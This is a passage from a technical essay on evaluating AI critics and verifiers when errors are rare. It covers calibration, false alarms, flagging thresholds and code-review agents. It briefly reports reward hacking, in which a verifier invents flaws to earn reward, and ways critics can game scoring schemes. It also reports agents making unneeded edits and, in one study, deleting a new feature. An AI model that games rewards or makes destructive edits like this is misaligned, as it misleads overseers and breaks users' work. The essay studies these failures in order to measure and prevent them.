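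The models mostly became more reluctant to report errors. With the main wording, false alarms fell by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points on the three models compared with no earlier exchange, while detection of faulty solutions fell by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no reliable improvement in the models' ability to tell faulty solutions from correct ones, but their test for this was half as sensitive as their test for a shift in the threshold for reporting errors. They excluded two other models whose false-alarm rates barely responded to changes in instructions, and the earlier exchange slightly raised false alarms on one of them.

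The direction of such an effect is hard to predict. Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite a 2026 study by Temkit in which judgements drifted towards the tone of the preceding conversation, more strongly when that tone was negative. That would suggest a critic becomes harsher after finding an error. But on the one model where they could test this cleanly, an earlier exchange in which the model had found an error made it even more lenient. Neither result shows how a critic responds to error density itself. Mazaheri and Mazaheri did not vary how many earlier items were faulty, and they say they can't rule out that the models were adjusting to an expected error rate.

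The simplest precaution is to start a new conversation for every test item, so that earlier items can't affect the critic's judgment. If the critic reviews items in sequence in ordinary use, the evaluator needs to test it that way. For example, the same 100 faulty items could appear first at one per batch of 20, then at ten per batch. If recall differs, results from one density don't transfer to the other, and the test has to use batches like those in ordinary use.

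People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, observers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% of the images did.

The share of outputs that contain errors can also affect how many errors human raters find. Suppose raters find 93% of the errors in a calibration set where half the outputs are faulty, but only 70% in generation C's ordinary outputs, and wrongly mark 1% of sound outputs in both. A Rogan-Gladen correction based on the calibration set would then estimate the base rate at about 0.38% when it is actually 0.5%. A better way to measure the raters' detection rate is to mix known errors into their ordinary work without telling them. Adding 100 known errors to 10,000 of C's outputs would raise the share of faulty outputs from 0.5% to only about 1.5%.

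### Why natural density can ruin a training set

The share of faulty items in a training set affects what the critic learns. Suppose that reinforcement learning gives a critic a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. If 0.5% of the items are faulty, as in generation C, the critic from the running example would earn 0.95 on average, but a critic that always answered "sound" would earn 0.995. If 90% are faulty, the example critic would earn about 0.82, and one that always answered "faulty" would earn 0.90. The example critic earns more than both of these only if between about 6% and 83% of the items are faulty.

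Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a verifier for mathematical solutions on data that contained more wrong solutions than right ones, and the verifier tended to call everything wrong. They then sampled equal numbers of each. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) also balances its reinforcement learning data, to keep the model from relying on how common each verdict is instead of reasoning about the answer. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to check solutions. Half of its checking examples have "correct" as the target verdict, and half have "incorrect".

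Researchers were balancing right and wrong answers in training data by 2022, when Saunders and colleagues trained models to judge and critique answers to synthetic tasks, such as adding numbers and alphabetizing words. They used 100,000 examples of judging whether an answer had a flaw, exactly half of them with wrong answers, and 50,000 examples of critiques, all of wrong answers. When a model was so accurate or so inaccurate that one kind of answer was scarce, they occasionally had to repeat tasks.

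A developer could keep the natural mix and give faulty items a larger reward instead. For generation C, each faulty item would need 199 times the weight of a sound one to balance the totals. Training would then depend heavily on a few examples, so planting more errors is usually better.

### Correcting a critic's scores for the real error rate

A critic trained on half-faulty data learns to expect an error half of the time. If it gives each output a probability of being faulty, the evaluator can correct that probability for the real base rate. Let d be the density in training and b the base rate in use. Working in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p),

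corrected odds = original odds × [ b/(1 − b) ] / [ d/(1 − d) ].

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. For a critic trained at 50% and used on generation C, the correction multiplies these odds by 0.005/0.995, which gives 0.045, or a probability of about 0.04. An output that looked almost certainly faulty is therefore probably sound. The same critic's scores mean different things for the three generations:

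| Score after half-faulty training | Corrected for A | Corrected for B | Corrected for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

For generation C, an error is more likely than not only when the score exceeds 0.995. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the outputs, so it can't make the critic better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. It changes the probability of error that a given score corresponds to, and so where the threshold for flagging should go.

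The formula assumes that the original scores are calibrated on the training mix, so that 90% of the items with a score of 0.9 are faulty. It also assumes that only the proportions of faulty and sound items differ between training and use, so the faulty items in training have to look like natural errors and the sound ones like ordinary sound outputs. For generation C, the upper end of the scale matters most, because scores of 0.99 and 0.999 lead to different decisions. The evaluator should check the corrected scores against labelled outputs, since a small calibration error in that range can make a large difference.

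A free-text critique can't be corrected in this way because it contains no odds to multiply. CriticGPT, in its usual setting, commented on about four passages per answer. These comments don't show how close the critic came to writing none, so a reader can't work out which ones it would have dropped if it had expected fewer errors.

The fix is to attach a score to the critique. Saunders and colleagues did this by asking the model separately whether the answer had a flaw and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Yang and colleagues generate 16 critiques of each solution and score it by the share that call it correct. This works for choosing among several solutions but is too coarse for detecting rare errors. Suppose 15 of the 16 critiques report an error. If we treat that share as a calibrated probability of error, the correction for generation C lowers it to about 7%. The only higher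 score is 16 out of 16, which a solution could get whether its probability of error is 0.99 or 0.999.

### What experiments show about the best training density

CriticGPT's training data was mostly code with inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code, and these critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. They measured this with GPT-4 imitating the human ratings, and did not present human evaluations because the gap was so large. The result suggests that inserted bugs were valuable at that amount of computation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of error density, since they suspect that the lower agreement among raters described earlier caused the gap.

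*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest test of the ratio. Shum and colleagues trained models to read a coding agent's whole attempt at a task and score how likely it was to have succeeded. They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the share of failed attempts from 33% to 89%. They tested the models on attempts by two generators, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of successes.

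| Share faulty in training | AUC, Flash | Calibration error, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 50% | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
| 67% | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
| 80% | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
| 89% | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

The share of failures in the training data had little effect on how well the models ranked attempts, but a large effect on how well their scores were calibrated. This is roughly what the odds formula predicts. Flash fails on about 48% of the test tasks and Max on about 33%, so a model trained on 89% failures greatly overestimates how often they fail, especially for Max. Correcting the scores might remove much of this error. Calibration didn't always worsen as the share of failures rose, since it was better at 80% than at 67%. The amount of training data also mattered.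 In a separate comparison, a model trained on 500 examples had about seven times the calibration error of one trained on 100,000.

Shum and colleagues preferred the 33% mix overall, but they could not test a lower share of failures because they had too few successful attempts. *DICE* (2025), which trains small models to correct the reasoning of larger ones, did test lower shares. It used 5,000 training examples, of which 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% contained a wrong answer. The 50% mix worked best and was the most stable. Training with more correct answers made the small model less likely to spoil a correct answer, which helped when it worked with stronger models. The same reasoning would favour adding correct examples to a critic's training data as the generator improves, although a corrector isn't quite a critic.

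Both experiments fixed the total number of examples, so adding sound items meant removing faulty ones. A developer training a critic for generation C can add sound items without removing faulty ones, because sound outputs are plentiful. It would therefore be useful to compare, say, a set of 5,000 faulty and 5,000 sound items with a set of the same 5,000 faulty items and 45,000 sound ones. In the larger set, the critic would see many more of the unusual but harmless outputs that cause false alarms. The proportion of faulty items would be 10%, which is still high enough for the working critic to earn more reward than one that always answers "sound".

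If the developer added 45,000 of generation C's outputs to the set as extra sound items without checking them, about 225 would contain natural errors. That is a small share of the set, but if all the correctly labelled errors were planted, these would be the only natural errors in it, and training would reward the critic for ignoring them. People could remove some of them by checking the outputs where the partly trained critic disagrees with the "sound" label, but this would not catch those the critic already misses.

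## Measuring false alarms and nitpicks on sound outputs

Of 10,000 outputs from generation C, 9,950 are sound, so a critic spends nearly all its time reviewing work with no serious errors. Tests with planted errors don't measure how the critic behaves on sound outputs. Measuring that requires a set of sound outputs and people to judge every complaint the critic makes about them.

### Why rare errors favour nitpicking

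McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT's longer critiques were more likely both to catch the bug and to contain a nitpick or an invented error. A score that counts only catches therefore rewards long lists of complaints, and those lists contain more needless remarks per catch as errors become rare. Suppose the critic from the running example adds one remark to every answer, and these remarks catch a tenth of the errors it would otherwise have missed. Recall rises by two points on both generation A and generation C. On A, the critic makes 40 more catches and 8,000 needless remarks about sound outputs, or 200 per catch. On C, it makes one more catch and 9,950 needless remarks.

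Some critics have to criticize every answer. CriticGPT's usual version generated up to 28 candidate critiques of an answer and forced each one to begin by quoting a passage to comment on. It then chose the critique with the highest sum of a quality score and a bonus for each quoted passage. This works well when every answer in the test contains a bug, but it prevents the critic from returning an empty critique when an answer is sound.

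Human raters can add to the problem during training. CriticGPT's contractors ranked several critiques of the same answer. If the answer is sound and every critique complains about something, one of the complaints will usually rank first. The raters have no real error to look for, so style and confidence probably affect their rankings more. With unmodified outputs from generation C, 199 out of 200 comparisons would have no real error to find.

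### Rewarding the right verdict for the wrong reasons

A critic can also earn a reward for a correct verdict that it supports with invented errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and then score it 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was generally sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. If the response had the right format, the reward was 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and an expert's. The reward did not depend on whether the listed problems existed, so on a flawed proof the verifier could invent problems and still earn full reward if its score was right.

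Shao and colleagues fixed this with a second model that checks the verifier's analyses. Experts graded a sample of the analyses on whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. The researchers trained the second model to imitate these grades, then multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's grade. Suppose an expert has scored a proof 0.5 and the verifier can't find the flaw. Before the change, the verifier earned a reward of 1 if it guessed 0.5 and invented a problem, but only 0.5 if it reported no problems and scored the proof 1. With the second model, inventing a problem earns 0 and reporting none still earns 0.5.

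The average quality grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed equally accurate. The true improvement may be smaller, because the second checker assigned the quality grades and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it. But the unchanged accuracy makes it unlikely that the verifier simply stopped reporting problems.

The grading rules treat an analysis that reports no defects as reasonable even if the proof is obviously wrong, because the other part of the reward penalizes the miss. That is sensible for training on a mix with many flawed proofs. But if the same rules were used to measure quality on generation C's outputs, a critic that never reported anything would get a perfect grade.

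### Building a sound test set

The best source of sound test items is a random sample of the current generator's ordinary outputs. An evaluator shouldn't remove the odd-looking ones, because unusual but correct answers are likely to cause many of the false alarms. Screening the sample with the critic under test would be worse, since it would remove every output the critic flags.

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has one of the more carefully built sets of sound items in code review. The researchers collected old pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and had a language model read each discussion three times to find changes that reviewers had requested. Pull requests with no requested changes became candidates for the clean set, and the researchers removed any for which a later bug fix pointed to a problem the reviewers had missed. Two annotators independently checked each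 item in a random sample of the rest. The benchmark contains 500 clean pull requests and 500 that needed changes.

Two of their choices make the clean set less like everyday work. They excluded pull requests that had received no comments, which probably removed many of the simplest sound changes. They also matched the clean items to the others in size and similar properties, so that a tool couldn't pass by guessing that small changes are fine. The matching is useful, but the resulting false-alarm rate applies to an artificial mix. An evaluator who wants the everyday rate can keep the random sample and report the results separately for small and large outputs.

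### Why someone has to check every flag

Zeng and colleagues count any comment on a clean pull request as a false positive by definition. That rule is safe only if the set contains almost no undetected errors. Suppose an evaluator takes 10,000 of generation C's outputs, assumes that all of them are sound, and tests a critic with 80% recall and a true false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

| | Outputs | Flagged by the critic |
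|---|---|---|
| Actually faulty | 50 | 40 |
| Actually sound | 9,950 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 50 |

Of the critic's 50 apparent false alarms, 40 point to real errors, so its measured false-alarm rate is 0.5%, five times the true rate. The same contamination hardly matters for the critic in the running example, whose measured rate would be 5.4% instead of 5%. Contamination becomes serious when the true false-alarm rate is well below the share of faulty items in the set.

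Adjudicating the flagged outputs solves most of this problem with little work. People read only the 50 flagged outputs, find that 40 contain real errors, and remove those 40 from the set. The 10 faulty outputs that the critic didn't flag stay in, but they only change the denominator from 9,950 to 9,960, which makes no practical difference. Estimating how many flagged outputs are faulty and subtracting that number is much less reliable. If the evaluator assumed 60% recall in this example, the corrected false-alarm rate would be about 0.2%, twice the true value.

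Adjudicators make mistakes too. If they wrongly reject 4 of the 40 real errors, the measured rate rises to 0.14%. They may also accept an invented error because the critic explains it well. For code, the best evidence that an error is real is an input that makes the program fail. The evaluator can also mix in the critic's comments on outputs with planted errors, so adjudicators can't assume every complaint is false.

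### How many sound outputs the test needs

By the rule of three, a critic must review about 3,000 sound outputs without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. *Sphinx* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing pull requests, has 450 buggy examples and 50 confirmed bug-free ones, for which the only right answer is "No comment". No false alarms on those 50 would show only that the rate is below about 6%.

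A good critic can easily fail the 3,000-item test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A larger test can allow a few false alarms and still support the same conclusion. Putting the upper limit at 0.1% takes about 4,750 sound outputs with one false alarm and about 6,300 with two. The evaluator should choose the size in advance, because adding items until the critic passes makes a lucky pass more likely.

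Adjudicators need to read only the outputs that the critic flags. Among 3,000 unchecked outputs from generation C, about 15 are faulty, and a critic with 80% recall would flag about 12 of them. Adjudicators would read those 12 and any false alarms. Running the critic five times on 600 outputs is no substitute for running it once on 3,000, because a critic that makes an error on an output will often repeat it.

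### Four categories of complaint

False alarms include both nitpicks and invented errors, which differ greatly in the harm they do. A programmer who acts on a nitpick wastes a few minutes, but one who acts on an invented error may break working code. The two also need different remedies, because a higher severity cut-off can remove nitpicks, while an invented error usually means that the critic misunderstood the task or the answer.

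A practical scheme puts every complaint into one of four categories. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, use three for code review, and the two schemes line up roughly as follows:

| Category | What the adjudicator finds | Nearest category in CR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | The problem exists and is serious enough to count | Bug Hit if it matches the known bug, otherwise usually Valid Suggestion |
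| Valid minor point | The problem exists and is worth fixing, but is below the cut-off | Valid Suggestion |
| Nitpick | The complaint is true but too trivial to act on | Noise |
| Invented error | The problem does not exist | Noise |

Suppose the task is to write a function that averages a non-empty list of numbers, and the function works. If its documentation calls the result a median, noting the mistake is a valid minor criticism. Asking for a longer variable name is a nitpick. A claim that the function divides by the wrong number is an invented error. So is a complaint that it fails on an empty list, because the task rules out that input.

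Adjudicators should also record how serious the critic said the problem was. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT sometimes overstated severity. A critic raises a false alarm if it presents a small point as a serious bug, but not if it correctly labels the point as small. The false-alarm rate is then the share of sound outputs in which the critic reports at least one serious error. The evaluator can separately report the number of nitpicks and minor points per output.

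CR-Bench doesn't separate nitpicks from invented errors, and its main measures combine bugs with suggestions. The usefulness rate is the share of comments that are either bug hits or valid suggestions. The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of those comments divided by the number of noise comments. It adds no information beyond the usefulness rate, because a usefulness rate of U always gives a ratio of U/(1 − U).

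### How critics can game these schemes

The simplest way for a critic to do well on a set of sound outputs is to report nothing. On *Sphinx*, a critic that always answers "No comment" gets full marks for the bug-free part. Evaluators can guard against this by measuring recall on faulty outputs with the same critic, prompt and settings, and reporting the two results together.

CR-Bench's ratio of useful comments to noise has the opposite weakness. When Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.2 review 174 pull requests in a single pass, 84% of its comments were useful, but fewer than 4% identified the known bug. Nearly all the useful comments were therefore other valid suggestions. The published rates imply about 1,100 useful comments and 216 noise comments. The critic could raise its ratio from 5.1 to about 9.7 by adding 1,000 safe suggestions, such as ideas for extra tests, without finding another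 bug.

The CriticGPT questionnaire recorded whether a critique contained at least one nitpick and at least one invented error. A critique with six nitpicks gets the same answer as a critique with one, so adding more after the first doesn't count against the critic.

A critic can also exploit the four-category scheme. It can give vague advice that nobody can prove false, such as a request to "verify" some logic. It can pack several complaints into one comment, or present a nitpick as a minor point. Adjudicators can counter this by splitting comments into single claims and classifying any claim that identifies no specific problem as a nitpick. The boundary between a nitpick and a minor point will remain partly a matter of taste, so two people should classify a sample independently to show how much the counts depend on the adjudicator.

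### Critics that reject correct code

The clearest evidence that the wording of a request can create false alarms comes from Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They took more than 700 programming tasks from three public benchmarks and paired a correct solution to each with a buggy one. Five models judged whether each program met its requirement, without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a fix as well if the answer was no. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive case, so their false negative rate is the false-alarm rate here. On the benchmark HumanEval, it came out as follows:

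| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Every model had a higher false-alarm rate when asked for a fix than when asked only for a verdict. Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o caught the 4 buggy programs it had missed with the shortest, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the size of the rates.

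Most of these rejections cited errors that didn't exist. Of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 48% were claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example that could prove it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% were claims of a boundary error, such as an off-by-one mistake, and 12% were based on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, probably because the prompt was only about whether the code met its requirement.

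The true false-alarm rates could be lower, because some of the rejections may have been justified. Jin and Chen assumed the reference solutions were correct and didn't check whether each complaint was valid, although they acknowledge that a description can allow more than one reasonable behaviour.

They also tested a filter that runs the critic's proposed fix. The filter overturns the rejection if the original program passes the tests and the "fixed" one either behaves the same way or fails. This reduced the average false-alarm rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, but most models then accepted slightly more buggy programs. The filter used the benchmark's own tests, though, and a developer with tests that good would need a critic less. It is more useful to adjudicators, who can run both versions to see whether the reported error makes any difference.

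### Agents that edit code that needs no change

When an agent can edit the code it reviews, a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary edit. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, took 200 real bug reports, applied the accepted fix to each project, then gave agents the outdated reports. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from tests and documentation. The agents made other edits in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and the software that ran it.

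Instructions made a large difference here too. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone 60.5% of the time. Telling it to reproduce the bug before fixing it lowered this to 47.5%, but telling it to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or make no change raised it to 88.5%. More reasoning effort had no significant effect. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents need to know that doing nothing counts as success. The same is probably true of critics, so a review prompt should explicitly allow "no errors found".

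The better instruction also led GPT-5.4 mini to leave more faulty fixes in place. In 150 cases where someone had applied an incorrect or incomplete fix, the model wrongly left the code alone 77% of the time when given only the bug report, and 94% of the time when the prompt also gave it the option to make no change. On bugs that nobody had tried to fix, the wording did not clearly change how many it resolved. A prompt that reduces false alarms therefore needs testing on subtle errors as well as obvious ones.

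A bug report leads an agent to expect a fault more than a neutral request for a review does. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, asked agents to review pull requests against a project's conventions and fix any problems. Three models each reviewed the five correct pull requests five times. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary code edits in 64% of its 25 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 100% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 80%. In its other five runs, Fable deleted the new feature.

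These percentages come from only five pull requests, so they are weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen elsewhere. Wynter also counted every code edit as unnecessary, without checking whether any were improvements. When the agents were instead told to fix the findings of an external checker, which had found nothing, they made no edits in 75 runs. Wynter's company sells that checker. The instructions differed as well, so the comparison doesn't show that the checker prevented the edits. Even if the checker's clean record is accurate, zero false alarms on five independent changes is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 45%.

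*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 7,660 successful attempts by coding agents and found that about 11% of the code units in an average patch were unneeded. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 11 of 18 models left less unneeded code than the human developers had. When agents audited their own patches for unneeded code, most of what they removed was unneeded, but they found only about a third of the unneeded code. So asking a model to look for faults doesn't always produce many false alarms.

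### Noise in code review

Real reviewing tools produce many unwanted comments, although how many depends on who judges them. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the tool with the best overall results, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.1 false positives per pull request, while the noisiest combination of tool and model averaged 7.6. Only 17% of the best tool's comments matched a change that the human reviewers had wanted. On pull requests that needed changes, the share was between 30% and 44%, depending on how many changes they needed, so comments on clean pull requests explain much of the low overall figure.

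The researchers then read 100 of this tool's false positives about how the code behaves. They attributed 48% to ignoring the surrounding code, 17% to treating any large modification as a risk, 16% to vague advice and 13% to unfamiliarity with the project's conventions. In one case, the tool warned that a variable might have the wrong type, even though the same change had explicitly given it the right one. None of the main categories was for comments that were actually correct, so the analysis doesn't test whether every "false positive" was false.

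In CR-Bench, Pereira and colleagues compared a single pass by GPT-5.2 with a setup that repeatedly told the model to look for bugs it had missed. Recall rose from 27% to 33%, but the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 5.11 to 1.95. The published rates imply 10 more bugs found and about 160 more noise comments. The total number of comments fell from about 1,320 to 1,120 because the model made far fewer valid suggestions, so counting comments would have missed the increase in noise. Another language model classified the comments. Every pull request in the test contained a known bug, so these figures don't give a false-alarm rate on sound code.

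Field data are harder to interpret. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45% of pull requests reviewed only by automated agents, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. They examined the 98 agent-reviewed pull requests that were closed without merging, and in 60% of them, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem. Because they identified important comments partly by keywords for problems such as crashes and security holes, they could have missed useful comments in plainer words. They didn't calculate the same figure for merged pull requests, so we can't tell whether the closed ones had noisier reviews, let alone whether noise led people to close them.

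The CriticGPT study found a trade-off in 2024 between missing fewer problems and making fewer false claims. On natural bugs, ChatGPT's critiques contained nitpicks and invented errors much more often than human critiques did. CriticGPT reduced the rate considerably, but McAleese and colleagues still described it as "quite high". People who edited CriticGPT's comments produced fewer nitpicks and invented errors than the model did alone, but more than people working without it. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. Changing the bonus for each quoted passage moved CriticGPT between short critiques with few false claims and longer ones that missed less. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training.

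## Setting the flagging threshold for the new error rate

Almost any critic can run at a higher or lower flagging threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed errors. A threshold that suited generation A will usually be too low for generation C, even if the critic judges outputs from both equally well.

### How the base rate determines precision

With a base rate of b, a recall of r and a false-alarm rate of f, a critic raises correct and false flags in the ratio b·r to (1 − b)·f. The odds that a flag is correct are therefore:

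odds = b/(1 − b) × r/f.

Before the critic reads an output, the odds that it is faulty are b/(1 − b). A flag multiplies those odds by r/f. For the critic in the running example, r/f is 80/5, or 16, whichever generation it reviews.

| Generation | Odds of an error before review | Odds after a flag | Precision | False-alarm rate needed for 80% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 16 to 4 | 80% | 5% |
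| B | 1 to 24 | 16 to 24 | 40% | 0.83% |
| C | 1 to 199 | 16 to 199 | 7% | 0.10% |

The last column assumes that recall stays at 80%. Higher recall alone would do little to improve precision. If the critic caught all of generation C's errors but still flagged 5% of sound outputs, its precision would rise only from 7% to 9%.

Raising the threshold to cut the critic's false-alarm rate to 0.1% would also lower its recall. Suppose the critic assigns each output a suspicion score, and the scores of faulty and sound outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. A recall of 80% at a false-alarm rate of 5% puts the curves about 2.5 standard deviations apart. Reaching 80% precision on generation C by raising the threshold alone would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%, where recall is 14%. The critic would then catch 7 of the 50 errors in 10,000 outputs and raise about 2 false alarms. Keeping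 80% recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would require a better critic that separates the curves by 3.9 standard deviations. Real scores rarely follow bell curves exactly, especially in the tails, so these figures only illustrate how much recall can be lost by raising the threshold.

### The cost rule

Whether 80% precision is worth that much recall depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a given output is faulty. Flagging the output has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper when

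p/(1 − p) > F/M,

which is the same as p > F/(F + M). *Misaligned by Design* (2025) credits the machine-learning version of this rule to Elkan (2001), and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces the cost-based approach in medicine back to Pauker and Kassirer.

The odds p/(1 − p) are the odds before review multiplied by the strength of the critic's evidence, meaning how many times more likely this score is for a faulty output than for a sound one. The evidence therefore has to exceed

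F/M × (1 − b)/b.

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, that is 4 for generation A, 24 for B and 199 for C.

The critic's average flag multiplies the odds of an error by 16, but the rule applies to each flag separately, including the weakest. In the bell-curve example, an output at the 5% threshold multiplies the odds by only about 2.7. Flagging that output makes sense on generation A if a miss is at least 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and on generation C if a miss is at least 73 times as bad.

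Some misses do cost that much. If dismissing a false alarm takes ten minutes, a bug that takes 17 hours to clean up costs about 100 times as much. Here is where the rule would put the threshold for 10,000 of generation C's outputs, again with bell curves:

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Flag if the probability of error exceeds | Errors caught, of 50 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
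| 1 | 50% | 9 | 4 | 72% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 26 | 72 | 26% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 42 | 639 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 49 | 2,749 | 2% |

In the third row, the threshold that minimizes the combined harm from misses and false alarms has a precision of only 6%. The rule assumes that each false alarm adds the same harm, so the six-hundredth is no worse than the first. That assumption fails if people stop reading the flags or run out of time. A team that can check only 100 flags per 10,000 outputs should take the 100 highest scores, which puts it close to the second row however harmful a miss is.

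### Why a probability keeps its cut-off and a raw score doesn't

The cut-off F/(F + M) depends only on the harm from a false alarm (F) and the harm from a miss (M), not on the base rate. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the evaluator should flag every output whose probability of error exceeds 9.1%, for all three generations. The base rate affects only how many outputs reach 9.1%, and fewer of generation C's do. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated.

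A raw score has no such fixed meaning. When a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a cut-off of r/(r + r′) in place of 0.5, where r is the odds of an error in the data used to calibrate the scores and r′ is the odds in use. For a critic calibrated on generation A, r is 1/4, so the cut-off becomes 0.86 for B and 0.98 for C. An evaluator can instead correct the scores, using the formula for critics trained at another error density, and keep the cut-off at 0.5.

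With the cut-off fixed at a probability of 9.1%, the bell-curve critic behaves very differently on the three generations:

| Generation | False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | 95% | 55% |
| B | 5.5% | 81% | 38% |
| C | 0.7% | 52% | 26% |

When errors become rarer but misses and false flags do as much harm as before, it is best to accept some loss of both recall and precision. Keeping precision at 80% for every generation of models would mean treating misses as less and less important.

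A developer could build the costs into training, as the MetaCost method does, but *Misaligned by Design* points out that the model then needs retraining whenever the costs change. Changing a threshold applied after training takes seconds.

Without calibrated probabilities, an evaluator can set the threshold from the scores of sound outputs. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score among 10,000 sound outputs. Because this estimate rests on only ten false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If recall were 80%, precision on generation C would then be between 69% and 89%.

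People have to check those top-scoring outputs before the evaluator sets the threshold. Among 10,000 ordinary outputs from generation C, about eight of the ten highest-scoring ones would be real errors, at least with the bell-curve critic. If the evaluator assumed all 10,000 were sound, the threshold would be too high, with a true false-alarm rate of 0.02% and recall of 16% instead of 27%.

### Citation checkers at a realistic error rate

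Kim and colleagues did the same arithmetic for tools that detect invented references. Their benchmark has 2,526 bibliography entries covering 14 types of fault. They made most of the faulty entries by altering genuine ones or asking a model to invent plausible papers, and collected others from published work. In the main test set, 54% of entries were faulty. They compared 13 independent tools. One only looks up each paper's DOI (its permanent identifier), and the other 12 are language models that judged entries without any lookup.

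| Tool | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision with 54% faulty | Precision with 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 11% |
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 86% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 3% |

On the test set, 71% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. But at a base rate of 2%, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, 24 of every 25 of its flags would be false. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best independent tool, only about one in six flags would be correct.

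The tools rank in the same order in both precision columns. At a given base rate, the odds before review are the same for every tool, so the ranking depends only on recall divided by the false-alarm rate. But the base rate greatly affects whether a tool is usable. The precision of Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 2.9% at a base rate of 0.5% to 71.6% at a base rate of 30%.

The true figures for a conference may be worse than those in the 2% column. An audit by the company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. A paper usually cites dozens of works, so the share of citations that are faulty should be much lower than 1.1%, unless the audit missed most of them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that published findings give only a rough estimate of the base rate.

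The best choice of tool can also depend on the error rate, even if the order by precision stays the same. Among 10,000 citations with 2% faulty, Claude Opus 4.7 would catch 86 more fabrications than Gemini 2.5 Pro but raise about 1,020 more false alarms, or about 12 for each extra catch. It is the better choice only if a miss does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. On the benchmark's own mix of citations, it raises only 0.2 more false alarms for each extra catch, so it would be the better choice unless a false alarm did more than about five times as much harm as a miss. Kim and colleagues similarly favour a low false-alarm rate for a conference with few reviewers and rare fabrications, and high recall where fabrications are common, misses are very harmful, or people filter the flags afterwards.

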